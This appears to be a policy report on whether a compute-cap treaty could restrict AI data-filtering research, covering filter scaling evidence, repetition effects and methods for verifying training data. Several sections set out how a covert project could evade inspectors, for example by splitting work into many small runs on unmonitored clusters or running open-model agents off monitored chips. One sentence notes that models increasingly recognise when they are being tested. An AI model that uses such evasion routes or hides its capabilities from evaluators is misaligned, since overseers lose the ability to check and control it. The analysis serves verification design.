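A regulator can ignore narrow gains in most subjects. A better corpus for trivia questions, for example, doesn't bring anyone much closer to superintelligence. Gains in hacking or AI research are an exception, because a model can be dangerous in one respect and ordinary in all others.

An average over many tests would hide a large gain on one of them. If a filter raises the score on a hacking test by 10 points and leaves nineteen other scores unchanged, the average rises by only 0.5 points. If the average normally rises 4 points with ten times the compute, the filter appears to be worth about 1.3 times the compute. But if the hacking score normally rises 10 points with ten times the compute, the filter is worth ten times the compute on hacking. Its developer could stay under a cap of 10^24 FLOP and build a model that hacks as well as an ordinary one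 trained with 10^25 FLOP.

AI research is a special case because a narrow gain in it can become a broad one. A model that is better at designing filters, running experiments and finding errors in training code could speed up all the other work that an agreement is trying to slow. Agent benchmarks such as *ParetoRSI-Gym* already measure part of this skill. Text selected to raise scores on them would look like a specialised corpus, but it would help automate data curation. A judge could well count selecting such text as a step towards superintelligence under the MIRI agreement's wording. The case for restricting a hacking filter under that wording is weaker, and a regulator who cares about hacking would need another basis for acting.

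With methods like BETR, a developer can switch from a harmless target to a dangerous one by changing only the example questions. Around a thousand examples can be enough to steer the selection from an entire web corpus, so a public benchmark for a dangerous skill can also be used to select training data for that skill if it includes practice examples. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026), which describes an efficient method for selecting fine-tuning data, warns that such methods could make it easier to adapt models to malicious or dual-use tasks. It recommends documenting where the target examples came from and auditing the selected data before training.

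A tenfold gain in hacking may not be available. The Apple study covered only English text and fairly simple questions, and its largest gains were in school science, where one good page can supply the answer. Hacking and research take many steps, and models may learn them mostly in post-training. The studies described here did not measure how much pretraining data selection helps with either. The same corpus might also help people who defend computer systems.

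A regulator therefore needs to directly measure each skill on a short list of dangerous ones, as well as the average over general tests. If a gain in one of these skills doesn't carry over to other subjects, that should not reassure the reviewer, although it would count in the developer's favour for other skills. The reviewer should still use new private questions and repeated runs to check that the model has gained the skill and not just memorized a test.

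## Whether the gains hold at larger scale

Almost all the gains in the filtering and mixing studies were measured in runs of 10^22 FLOP or less. The drafts allow monitored runs up to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest developers already use far more than that. A filter that saves compute in a small run could save less in a large one, because the larger run may use up the filtered text.

### When a filtered corpus runs out

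DCLM's filtered corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens. How many times a training run must repeat it depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given amount of compute, but many developers train smaller models for much longer because they are cheaper to run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses a ratio of 600, taken from DeepSeek V4. With the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, these ratios give the following numbers of passes through the corpus.

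| Training compute (FLOP) | Passes at 20 tokens per parameter | Passes at 600 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| 10^24 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 11 | 59 |
| 10^30 | 480 | 2,600 |

A run at the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would need at most a few passes over the corpus. Mohri and colleagues use a 2025 model to estimate the largest pretraining runs at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a run of that size would need between 11 and 59 passes. The real supply is smaller than 3.8 trillion tokens because the corpus still contains many near-duplicates.

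### What a repeated token is worth

The usual rule of thumb for repeating training text comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and others. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, up to about four passes over the same text work almost as well as new text, further passes help until roughly the sixteenth, and passes after the fortieth add nothing.

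Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, replaced this fixed rule with a formula. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens, repeated them many times, and worked out how much fresh text would have lowered the loss by the same amount. For r extra passes,

value in fresh passes = 1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

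where R is the most that endless repetition can add. In their fit, R falls as models and corpora grow together. The table applies the fitted formula to models with 20 unique tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | R | Value of three extra passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

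Only the top row is within the range of the experiments. By this formula, a model with 3 billion parameters should be trained for about four passes over the data, and larger models for fewer. But when Qin and colleagues fitted the formula to their two smallest models and used it to predict the loss of the larger ones, the typical error was about 8 per cent, larger than most differences in loss between competing corpora.

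*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead describes repetition as a penalty that grows faster than the number of passes, so the loss can eventually rise. The penalty is steepest for large models and small corpora. Qin and colleagues' fit has nearly the opposite pattern, with repetition adding less as the corpus grows. Neither formula is safe to apply to a corpus of several trillion tokens.

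Repetition does less harm when the rest of the training text is new. Sedova and colleagues mixed a small corpus of scarce text with a large supply of other text in more than 2,000 runs. They found that the best number of passes through the scarce text could reach 15 to 20. Developers also repeat filtered text on purpose. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a model with 20 billion parameters whose first training stage made four passes through 570 billion high-quality tokens.

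These effects can turn a good filter into a bad one. In a hypothetical example, a developer has a trillion tokens of raw text and a filter that keeps 100 billion of them. Each token it keeps is worth two raw ones, and R is 2.

| Tokens in the run | Passes through filtered text | Value of filtered text, in raw tokens | Value of raw text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 200 billion | 100 billion |
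| 400 billion | 4 | 510 billion | 400 billion |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 600 billion | 1 trillion |

The filter doubles the value of a short run but cuts the value of the longest run by 40 per cent. The example assumes that quality multiplies the value of a token by the same factor in every run. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) propose such a formula in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, but they fitted it to text with artificial noise, not to text selected by real filters. With real web text, the factor may also depend on model size.

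### The "Bitter Lesson" experiments

Mohri and colleagues, at Stanford, asked which corpus gives the best model with unlimited compute. For each corpus, they looked for the lowest loss that any model size and training length could reach. Their paper's title refers to a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, which argued that simple methods that make better use of growing compute eventually outperform methods built on human judgement.

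The team started with the DCLM contest's pool of 240 trillion tokens, which is Common Crawl before 2023 with only text extraction applied. Training on the whole pool repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so they drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one. This kept the relative sizes of the raw and filtered corpora the same as in the full pool. They compared five filters on the smallest sample.

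| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the document | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these three rules with similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The team trained a separate model for each length of training and tuned weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters towards zero to discourage memorization. They averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and a corpus of model-written text. All three are much cleaner than the raw web, so the test did not favour models trained on low-quality text.

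The unfiltered sample gave the worst model with little compute and the best model with the most compute. The smallest model never did as well on the unfiltered sample as on the output of the four looser filters, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions once they had trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. A model with a billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37.

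DCLM's filter keeps only 2.1 per cent of the 670 million tokens, or 14 million, which might be too few for a fair comparison. The team therefore gave the filtered set 100 million tokens, and the raw sample still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

### Shuffled words and random strings

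The team then added two kinds of nonsense text: strings of made-up words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and additional web pages with their words in random order. The largest set of shuffled pages was eight times the size of the original sample.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the random strings did less and less harm, with a small dose even helping slightly, and the shuffled pages became useful. After about 11 billion training tokens, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest dose, where it had not caught up when training ended at 100 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a page with its words shuffled still shows which words belong together, so a model can learn from it that "France" and "Paris" are connected.

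Their explanation for the difference between small and large models is capacity. A large model can handle bad text with parameters that don't interfere with the ones it uses for good text, while a small model has to share them. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, a matrix that can hold only r independent patterns. If the data contain patterns of strengths σ_1, σ_2 and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

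error = σ_(r+1)² + σ_(r+2)² + … + unavoidable noise

A small matrix has to leave some patterns out, and if the patterns in the junk are strong, it leaves out useful ones. Once r is at least the number of patterns, the junk does no harm. The proof assumes a linear model and perfectly separable kinds of text, so it makes the explanation plausible for language models but does not establish it.

More capacity doesn't protect a model from text that looks reliable but is wrong. If a model reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen, it will learn that. To see how common such text is, the team searched the pool for documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Documents that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one. The check was small and covered subjects with distinctive keywords, and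 it is weak evidence about health advice or politics.

### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

As samples grew, models needed more training on the raw text before they outperformed models trained on RefinedWeb. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten passes through 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters never reached that point on the largest sample. Larger models needed far fewer passes.

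Mohri and colleagues extended these crossing points to the full pool twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the pool. Each time, the points for different model sizes fell almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line gave a crossover near 10^30 FLOP. They cite a forecast that the largest training runs will reach 10^29 FLOP by 2030.

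The two lines agree on the total, but this is less reassuring than it looks because they describe models that differ in size by a factor of ten. At 10^30 FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained for 42 passes through the pool. Four passes means a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

Each line is also based on one point per model size, so on five at most. Where a training run stopped before the crossing, the team estimated the crossing by extending the loss curve. The full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The longest runs took two to three days on eight chips, or at most about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the projection extends to at least 500 million times as much compute.

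The reported crossovers allow a rough check on how sensitive the extrapolation is to its slope. With a billion parameters and four passes, the reported crossover for a pool of 3 billion tokens is at about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. To reach 10^30 FLOP at 240 trillion tokens, compute must grow as the pool size to the power 2.07. An exponent of 1.9 would put the crossover at about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, and 2.2 would put it at about 4.5 × 10^30. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 30 across this small range of exponents, and it could change much more if the exponent itself changes with scale.

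Several choices in the design probably make the crossover look too early:

- The projection uses only RefinedWeb. A looser filter, such as one that only removes text in other languages, runs out later and might stay ahead for longer.
- It compares models of the same size. A developer whose filtered corpus is exhausted could spend the remaining compute on a larger model.
- The small samples contain few duplicates, while the full pool contains a great many. The team doesn't expect this to change the conclusion, but it did not test it.
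- The experiments used no synthetic data. If developers can expand filtered text by rewriting it, they will run out later. Mohri and colleagues accept this, and add that filtered text might even stay ahead for good if raw text helps only by discouraging memorization.

Other gaps in the evidence could change the result in either direction. The models were all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token, whereas many current models use only some. None of them were post-trained. The evidence is mainly measurements of loss, and an earlier study of strict filters found that benchmark scores and loss on reference text can disagree, with one improving while the other gets worse.

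The experiments convincingly support a narrower claim, that whether a filter helps depends on how much compute the developer has per token of available text. The 10^30 figure is a rough guess at the amount of compute at which one filter, applied to all of Common Crawl, would go from helping to hurting.

### Keep rates that rise with compute

Filters can become less useful well before they become useless. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the BETR study, tested four keep rates on Nemotron-CC. Keeping 3 per cent worked best at 10^20 FLOP, 10 per cent at around 10^22 and 30 per cent at 10^23. The researchers fitted

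best keep rate in per cent = 4 × 10^−5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the best keep rate by a factor of about 1.8.

At the drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives keeping 40 per cent of the data, rising to 100 per cent at about 4 × 10^25. This is compatible with a crossover at 10^30 because Nemotron-CC is already clean and deduplicated, so keeping all of it still means using a filtered corpus. The BETR result concerns how strict a classifier should be after basic cleaning, while Mohri and colleagues' projection concerns whether to clean at all. Developers could drop the classifier first and the cleaning rules much later, consistent with both results.

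The formula is weak evidence for any particular rate. The scaling runs stopped at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the 30 per cent figure is an extrapolation. When the researchers held the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best keep rate rose much more slowly. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with ordinary quality classifiers and found no clear trend after accounting for noise. They suspect that the BETR study's reliance on extrapolation explains the difference. Their largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, so they could easily have missed a gradual trend.

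The BETR runs never repeated any text, so running out of it can't explain their trend. The case for looser filters is stronger where text is scarce. Sedova and colleagues ranked web pages with DCLM's classifier and used the best ones as the scarce part of a mixture. The top 1 per cent came to only 26 million tokens. Pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader band from the 90th to the 99th did. By 30 billion tokens, the broader band had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent. Strict filtering did harm in these experiments only because it left so little text that the model had to train on it repeatedly. When the team cut all the bands to the same size, the strictest selection gave the lowest loss throughout, and with pools five or ten times larger, the bands hardly differed.

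### Repeating the best text

Two studies found that a developer can keep a strict filter and train on the filtered text more than once. Fang and colleagues compared ten passes through part of DCLM's filtered corpus with one pass through RefinedWeb text, using the same total number of training tokens. DCLM's filter keeps the top tenth of that RefinedWeb text. Training on the filtered text gave better results at every budget they tested, up to a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP.

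How much repetition hurt depended on weight decay. At the largest budget, a model trained on a single pass through filtered text scored 55.0 on DCLM's CORE tasks. A model trained on ten passes through a tenth as much text scored 48.9 with the usual weight decay and 52.3 with twice as much. Much of the apparent loss from repetition therefore came from poor tuning, so comparing a repeated corpus with a fresh one requires tuning both runs.

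Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering remains worthwhile at any scale, but they expect a few passes through RefinedWeb to beat many passes through the stricter corpus if text is much scarcer than compute. This is broadly compatible with Mohri and colleagues' findings. On Mohri and colleagues' larger samples, a billion-parameter model needed several passes through the raw text before it overtook RefinedWeb, while Fang and colleagues gave the looser text only one pass.

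The second study covers a language with less text. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) started with 496 million German web pages. They used classifiers to find pages that were coherent, informative and educational, and kept the 5 per cent that passed all three tests, a core of 28 billion tokens. They then trained models on 100 billion tokens, making either 3.6 passes through the core or one pass through randomly chosen pages.

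| Parameters | Lead of the core over random pages, average of six tests | Correct answers after post-training, core | Correct answers after post-training, random pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 4.9 points | 14.4% | 9.1% |
| 1 billion | 5.1 points | 24.0% | 18.0% |

Doubling the larger model's training to 7.2 passes added another 2.1 points on the tests. Doubling added only 0.9 for the smaller model, so the larger model did not benefit less from repetition at this size. The core's lead also remained after post-training. Three language models judged the answers, so the percentages are approximate, but the differences are large.

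Repetition helps only if the filter is good. Aynetdinov and colleagues also trained for 4.8 passes on a German corpus that another team had filtered, and the resulting model did worse than one trained on random pages. Like Fang and colleagues, they made only one pass through the unfiltered text. They say it is unclear whether their findings hold at industrial scale. The largest direct comparison used about 6 × 10^20 FLOP.

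### The crossover and the compute cap

The drafts' ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a million times below the projected crossover. Even if the projection is a thousand times too high, a developer at the ceiling with access to all of Common Crawl would still do better with RefinedWeb's rules than with no filter. This suggests that filtering will help in capped or covert training even if it eventually stops helping the largest unrestricted runs. The evidence is strong at small budgets but becomes sparse before budgets reach the ceiling.

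| Training compute (FLOP) | Type of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 to 6 × 10^21 | Experiments | DCLM's classifier is worth about 2 to 2.6 times the compute |
| 6 × 10^20 | Experiments in German | Repeated high-quality text beats random pages |
| 1.9 × 10^22 | Experiments | Ten passes through filtered text beat one through looser text |
| 6 × 10^22 | Experiments | DCLM's classifier adds 1.0 to 1.5 points on ten tests |
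| 10^23 to 10^24 | Extrapolation | The best classifier keeps 30 to 40 per cent of clean text |
| 10^30 | Extrapolation | Raw text overtakes RefinedWeb |

The runs at 6 × 10^22 FLOP are the closest to the ceiling, and they show why one should convert gains in points into compute. On the DCLM pool, BETR's lead over unfiltered text on the ten tests it targeted fell from 6.3 points after 140 billion tokens to 3.2 points after 1.4 trillion. But the unfiltered model still needed nearly six times as much compute to reach the same score of 63.3. It took all 1.4 trillion tokens to get there, whereas the model trained on BETR's selection had already scored 62.3 after a tenth of that training and, by interpolation, would have reached 63.3 after about a sixth.

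None of this evidence suggests that filtering stops helping between 6 × 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The rising keep rate suggests that filtering helps most under a cap, but this is less certain because it depends on extrapolation, and even a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 2,000 times below the projected crossover. The largest developers today therefore probably still benefit from cleaning their text, although they may need looser classifiers than a small project would.

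The comparison also assumes that text is plentiful. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, raw text outperformed filtered text at well under 10^22 FLOP because the samples were tiny. If their projection also works in reverse, from compute to pool size, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at 10^24 FLOP for a pool of about 300 billion tokens, roughly an 800th of Common Crawl. A developer working in a language with little web text could therefore gain nothing from a strict filter. A covert project in English can download far more text than it has the compute to use, so a good filter would be an inexpensive way to reduce the number of chips it has to hide.

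A judge assessing how much a filter helps at the ceiling should not rely on small test models alone. Under the BETR formula, the best keep rate is about 5 per cent for a test run of 3 × 10^20 FLOP and 40 per cent for a run at 10^24, so a filter tuned on the small run may be too strict for the large one. Tests at two or three compute budgets would show whether the gain shrinks with scale. The judge can also use Mohri and colleagues' method, which shrinks both corpora until the test run repeats its text as often as the full run would. This reproduces the shortage of text but not the greater capacity of a large model, so the test may still overstate the benefit of a strict filter.

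## Whether a restriction could be checked

Inspectors can find a very large data centre by its size and power use. Research on filters and mixtures doesn't need such a conspicuous facility, because most of it consists of training small models and comparing their scores.

### How much compute past inventions took

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware. A quarter of the innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

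Barnett then found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, about 10^21 FLOP, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap at 8 H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The compute totals leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and private research at the big companies, so the true amounts were higher. But researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less compute. Compute per innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a given cap might block more research in future.

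Only two of the 36 entries concern the choice of text. One is a 2019 method for removing repeated lines from web pages, at 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP on hardware about as fast as two H100 chips. The other is annealing on high-quality data, or saving the best text for the end of training, when the parameter updates are getting smaller. Barnett takes the figure for annealing, 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP, from the DCLM paper. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have stopped both, but a cap at 8 chips would have allowed at least the first.

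The DCLM figure probably overstates the compute needed to find a good filter. The organisers' final model, with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by itself, but that run was for demonstrating the finished corpus. The runs used to choose the filter were much smaller.

### Four days on sixteen chips

In those comparisons, each model had 7 billion parameters and trained on about 140 billion tokens:

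6 × 7 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^11 ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP

That is a little over half the drafts' reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach the threshold, assuming 8-bit numbers and half the chips' top speed. The table uses the same assumptions for other runs.

| Run | FLOP | Time on 16 H100 chips | Runs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb test model (1.71 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens) | 2.9 × 10^20 | 5 hours | 1,700 |
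| DCLM filter comparison (7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens) | 5.9 × 10^21 | 4.3 days | 85 |
| Run at the reporting threshold | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 50 |
| DCLM's final model | 1.1 × 10^23 | 80 days | 4 or 5 |

The chips would also go unnoticed, because the MIRI agreement requires owners to keep chips in declared, monitored facilities only if a cluster exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s.

A threshold for single runs also doesn't count the combined compute of many runs. A programme of 300 DCLM-sized comparisons would use about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the ceiling for one run, without any run reaching the reporting threshold. One set of 16 chips would take three and a half years to finish the programme, but ten sets, costing around $5 million in total at 2025 prices, could finish it in about four months. The agreement forbids owners to network small clusters into a large one, but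 models trained to compare filters don't need to exchange information during training, so the ten sets could be in ten different cities.

An inspector might still argue that the programme counts as one run. The MIRI agreement's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", and a series of runs that differ only in their training text is a similar search. The developer would reply that each run trains a separate model, and the definition doesn't settle the point. Barnett mentions another option, a compute budget for each actor, such as 10^21 FLOP a month. That would allow one DCLM-sized comparison every six months, but three FineWeb-sized test models every month.

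Either rule requires someone to count the operations on small clusters. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster in the world with the power of about 8 H100 chips, and describes clusters of that size as effectively undetectable.

Scher points out that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so serious researchers eventually need bigger runs, which are easier to detect. This probably helps inspectors less with data work than with new architectures. DCLM's classifier still helped at 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and a developer who finds a filter too strict for a larger run can loosen it.

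### What an inspector would see of a new filter

Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on AI research, but doesn't settle which research to restrict. Five of these methods directly concern data. Those five apply to organisations that have declared themselves, or to chips that inspectors already monitor.

One is code review, in which AI systems would screen all the code at high-risk organisations and pass on only findings that matter to the agreement. A new mixing algorithm would be fairly easy to spot because it is a program. A new filter might be harder to spot, because changing a classifier's positive examples, which improved DCLM's classifier, can leave the code untouched. A new mixture may be only a different list of numbers in a settings file. The clearest sign in the code would be a script that trains many models on different text and ranks their scores.

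Inspectors could also check declared training runs for new methods, since someone who finds a better method on a small hidden cluster may need a large monitored one to make full use of it. The owner would have to submit the training code, and reviewers would confirm that every method in it was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This check could miss a new data filter, because filtering happens before training starts and the training code only has to read the resulting files. The MIRI agreement's reporting rules don't explicitly cover the filter or the pages it rejected. The technical body may request further documents, but inspectors would have to ask for both every time.

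The most direct check is to review the training data. If the sources are labelled, an inspector could work out the mixture by counting the tokens from each. Scher also suggests running detectors for AI-generated text to enforce a limit on synthetic data, and gives the example of a rule that no more than 5 per cent of training tokens be code. These rules concern what the text contains, but an inspector could not identify a better filter in the same way, because the pages it keeps are ordinary web pages that anyone could have downloaded. Scher warns that data improvements could be difficult to detect, and that it may be hard even to define and classify them in an agreement.

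If organisations had to register their research plans, an inspector would know in advance that a team meant to compare, for example, twenty sets of positive examples, but not whether the best set would give a gain of 1.02 or 3. Scher concedes that the effects of research are hard to predict and sees registration mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations and remove excuses. Filter research is especially hard to register because developers choose the next variant after seeing the last result. A plan could at least specify the number of trials and the tests used to judge them.

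The last of the five doesn't require any knowledge of the method. If an agreement holds compute and methods constant, a higher score than expected is a reason to investigate. But the effect of a filter may be too small to notice. If ten times the compute adds 5 points to a test average, a filter equivalent to 2.6 times the compute, the figure for DCLM's classifier on one pool, adds about 2 points. That is easy to see between two models that differ only in their data, but an inspector would be comparing a finished model with a prediction based on other companies' models, and could easily miss it. Scher notes that researchers can't yet predict abilities well from what goes into training, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. An unexpectedly high score could also come from a new architecture or from leaked test questions.

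Monitoring the power draw and memory traffic of chips, another of the 28, would do little to detect restricted data research, because a chip performs the same operations on a filtered page as on an unfiltered one. Many short runs might look suspicious, but ordinary tuning would produce the same pattern.

To detect secret projects, Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Researchers keep notes and logs, and someone who has left a team can describe what it was testing. The law would also deter people inspectors could not catch. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, though the paper calls this estimate speculative.

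### Proving which text a model learned from

A review of training data is useful only if the developer hands over the data it really used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check whether it has.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every document and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed.
2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different order. This makes it very hard to find a second, innocent-looking dataset that would lead to the same model.
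3. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and gives them to the verifier with the data, code and settings.
4. The verifier takes about 1 per cent of the documents and measures how well the checkpoints predict them.
5. The verifier retrains the model between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the result with what the developer reported.

The fourth step relies on a small effect. A model predicts a document a little better just after training on it, so the verifier computes

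memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

for the checkpoints before and after the document's turn. Suppose the held-out loss is 3.20 at both. If the document's loss falls from 3.19 to 3.05, memorization jumps from 0.01 to 0.15, and the developer probably did train on it. If many documents show no jump, the developer probably skipped them. (The figures are invented.) Leaving aside the retraining, these checks cost about 1.3 per cent of the compute of the original run. Choi and colleagues tested them on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and on public models with up to 1 billion.

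The method is better at finding missing text than extra text, because a verifier can't test for documents it has never seen. When Choi and colleagues secretly added text to one stretch of training, the memorization test did not detect it. Retraining that stretch exposed the addition, but a verifier has to pick the right stretch to retrain. If a developer hides extra text in 2 of 18 stretches and the verifier retrains 3 at random, the chance of missing both is 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16, or about 69 per cent. An unusually large change in the parameters can point to the right stretch, but a modest addition may not cause one. Scher says these methods need more research before an agreement could use them.

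*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that handles additions better. At every update, software records short fingerprints of the parameters and the text in a signed chain. It then replays a random 1 per cent of the updates to check that they follow the declared procedure. If replay were the only safeguard, a developer who falsified 100 updates would escape detection 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100), and one who falsified 500 would escape less than 1 per cent of the time. The parameter fingerprints make cheating harder still, because changing the model between updates usually alters them.

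In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or replace enough text to poison a model. It lengthened training by at most 19 per cent in the main tests, which used two chips. But the fast version depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for the research leaderboard they built, though a government with a secret project would have far more reason to attack the program.

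Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a statement about data without revealing the data, which could remove some of the need for trust. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that each update used the dataset and parameters the developer had committed to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and auditors can then ask for the result of any calculation on it. An auditor might ask what share of the text is code, or how the text scores on a known quality classifier, without reading it. According to Liu and Sharma, however, proofs that cover every update are usually too slow to be practical.

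### Why the corpus does not reveal the method

Even a perfect proof establishes only which text the model learned from, not which pages the developer rejected or which filters it tried and abandoned.

Because Common Crawl is public, an inspector could partly reconstruct a developer's filter by marking each Common Crawl page as kept in or missing from the developer's dataset, then training a classifier on those labels. The classifier would show what kind of page the filter tends to keep. It would not show which positive examples the developer used or how many alternatives it tried first, and the developer could claim to have bought the dataset or picked the websites by hand. If the filter was restricted, the inspector would also have to keep the classifier secret, since it would be a working copy of the filter.

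A better check would be for the developer to declare its filter and for inspectors to run it on a sample of the raw pages. This takes little compute, and a false declaration would show up as differences between the pages the filter keeps and those in the training data. But a true declaration doesn't reveal the research behind the filter. Rerunning DCLM's classifier would confirm that its training examples produced the corpus. It would not show that the organisers had compared those examples with Wikipedia and several other sets, and a less open developer could say that the examples were a lucky first guess. Inspectors can therefore check which methods a declared run used much more easily than whether anyone did research to find them.

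### Agents that run the experiments

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has observed that many past improvements in pretraining corpora look like ones that automated researchers could find by repeatedly changing the data, training a model and seeing how it performs. If so, progress on data could speed up a lot once AI does the research.

In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) used agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to filter pretraining data. Each agent wrote a program to select 2.6 per cent of the documents in ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that NVIDIA had already curated. Software then trained four copies of a 125-million-parameter model on a sample of the selection and returned their average score, and the agent tried again. Each search had 200 rounds, with about ten minutes of training per round, for a total of roughly 33 hours on four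 H100 chips. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the whole search took at most about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP, a fortieth of the reporting threshold for one run.

The agents' best programs had a lower loss than DCLM's classifier, RegMix and a perplexity filter at every model size. Their lead over a random sample of ClimbMix was at most 0.2 per cent and disappeared at 1.3 billion parameters. At that size, the best program scored 27.3 on DCLM's CORE tasks and the random sample scored 26.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

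The loss comparison also favours selections that resemble ClimbMix, because Meng and colleagues measured loss on held-out ClimbMix documents. Both winning programs picked a third to a half of their selection at random, which keeps the selection close to ClimbMix. The study is good evidence that agents can run the whole cycle without people, but it only weakly supports the claim that they find better data than people do. Improving a corpus that experts have already filtered is a hard test, and the three human-designed methods made the loss worse.

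In other work, agents select post-training data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, the coding agents Codex and Claude Code chose 20,000 or 50,000 examples from a set of 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, the agent also searches a public repository for datasets and, after each round, revises its written principles for choosing among them.

Automation would make declared research easier to check. Agents can log every trial, and Scher notes that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than closely monitoring people. Scher also proposes screening everything that AI systems read and write on monitored chips for signs of restricted research. The companies whose models powered AutoData could in principle have spotted the work this way. A hidden project that ran an open model on its own chips would avoid this screening,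 and with only a few people involved, it would also have fewer potential whistleblowers.

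## Where a restriction could draw the line

Inspectors could much more easily check which filter a declared training run used than find the research behind that filter. An agreement therefore has to decide which data work, if any, is worth the effort of restricting. That depends partly on how quickly better methods make a compute cap less effective.

### How fast a cap erodes

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, then after t years

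compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

Estimates of g vary widely. Scher and colleagues use 3, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which tracks only the models with the best methods of their time, estimates about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Patel and Han's 1.51 is the only one of these figures that covers data alone.

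The table applies five of these rates over five years to a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today. The last column gives the training time on 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that the MIRI agreement lets owners keep outside monitored facilities. Today, such a cluster would need two years to train the model.

| Yearly rate | Compute falls by a factor of | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100 chips |
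|---|---|---|---|
| 1.51 (data only) | 7.9 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 3 months |
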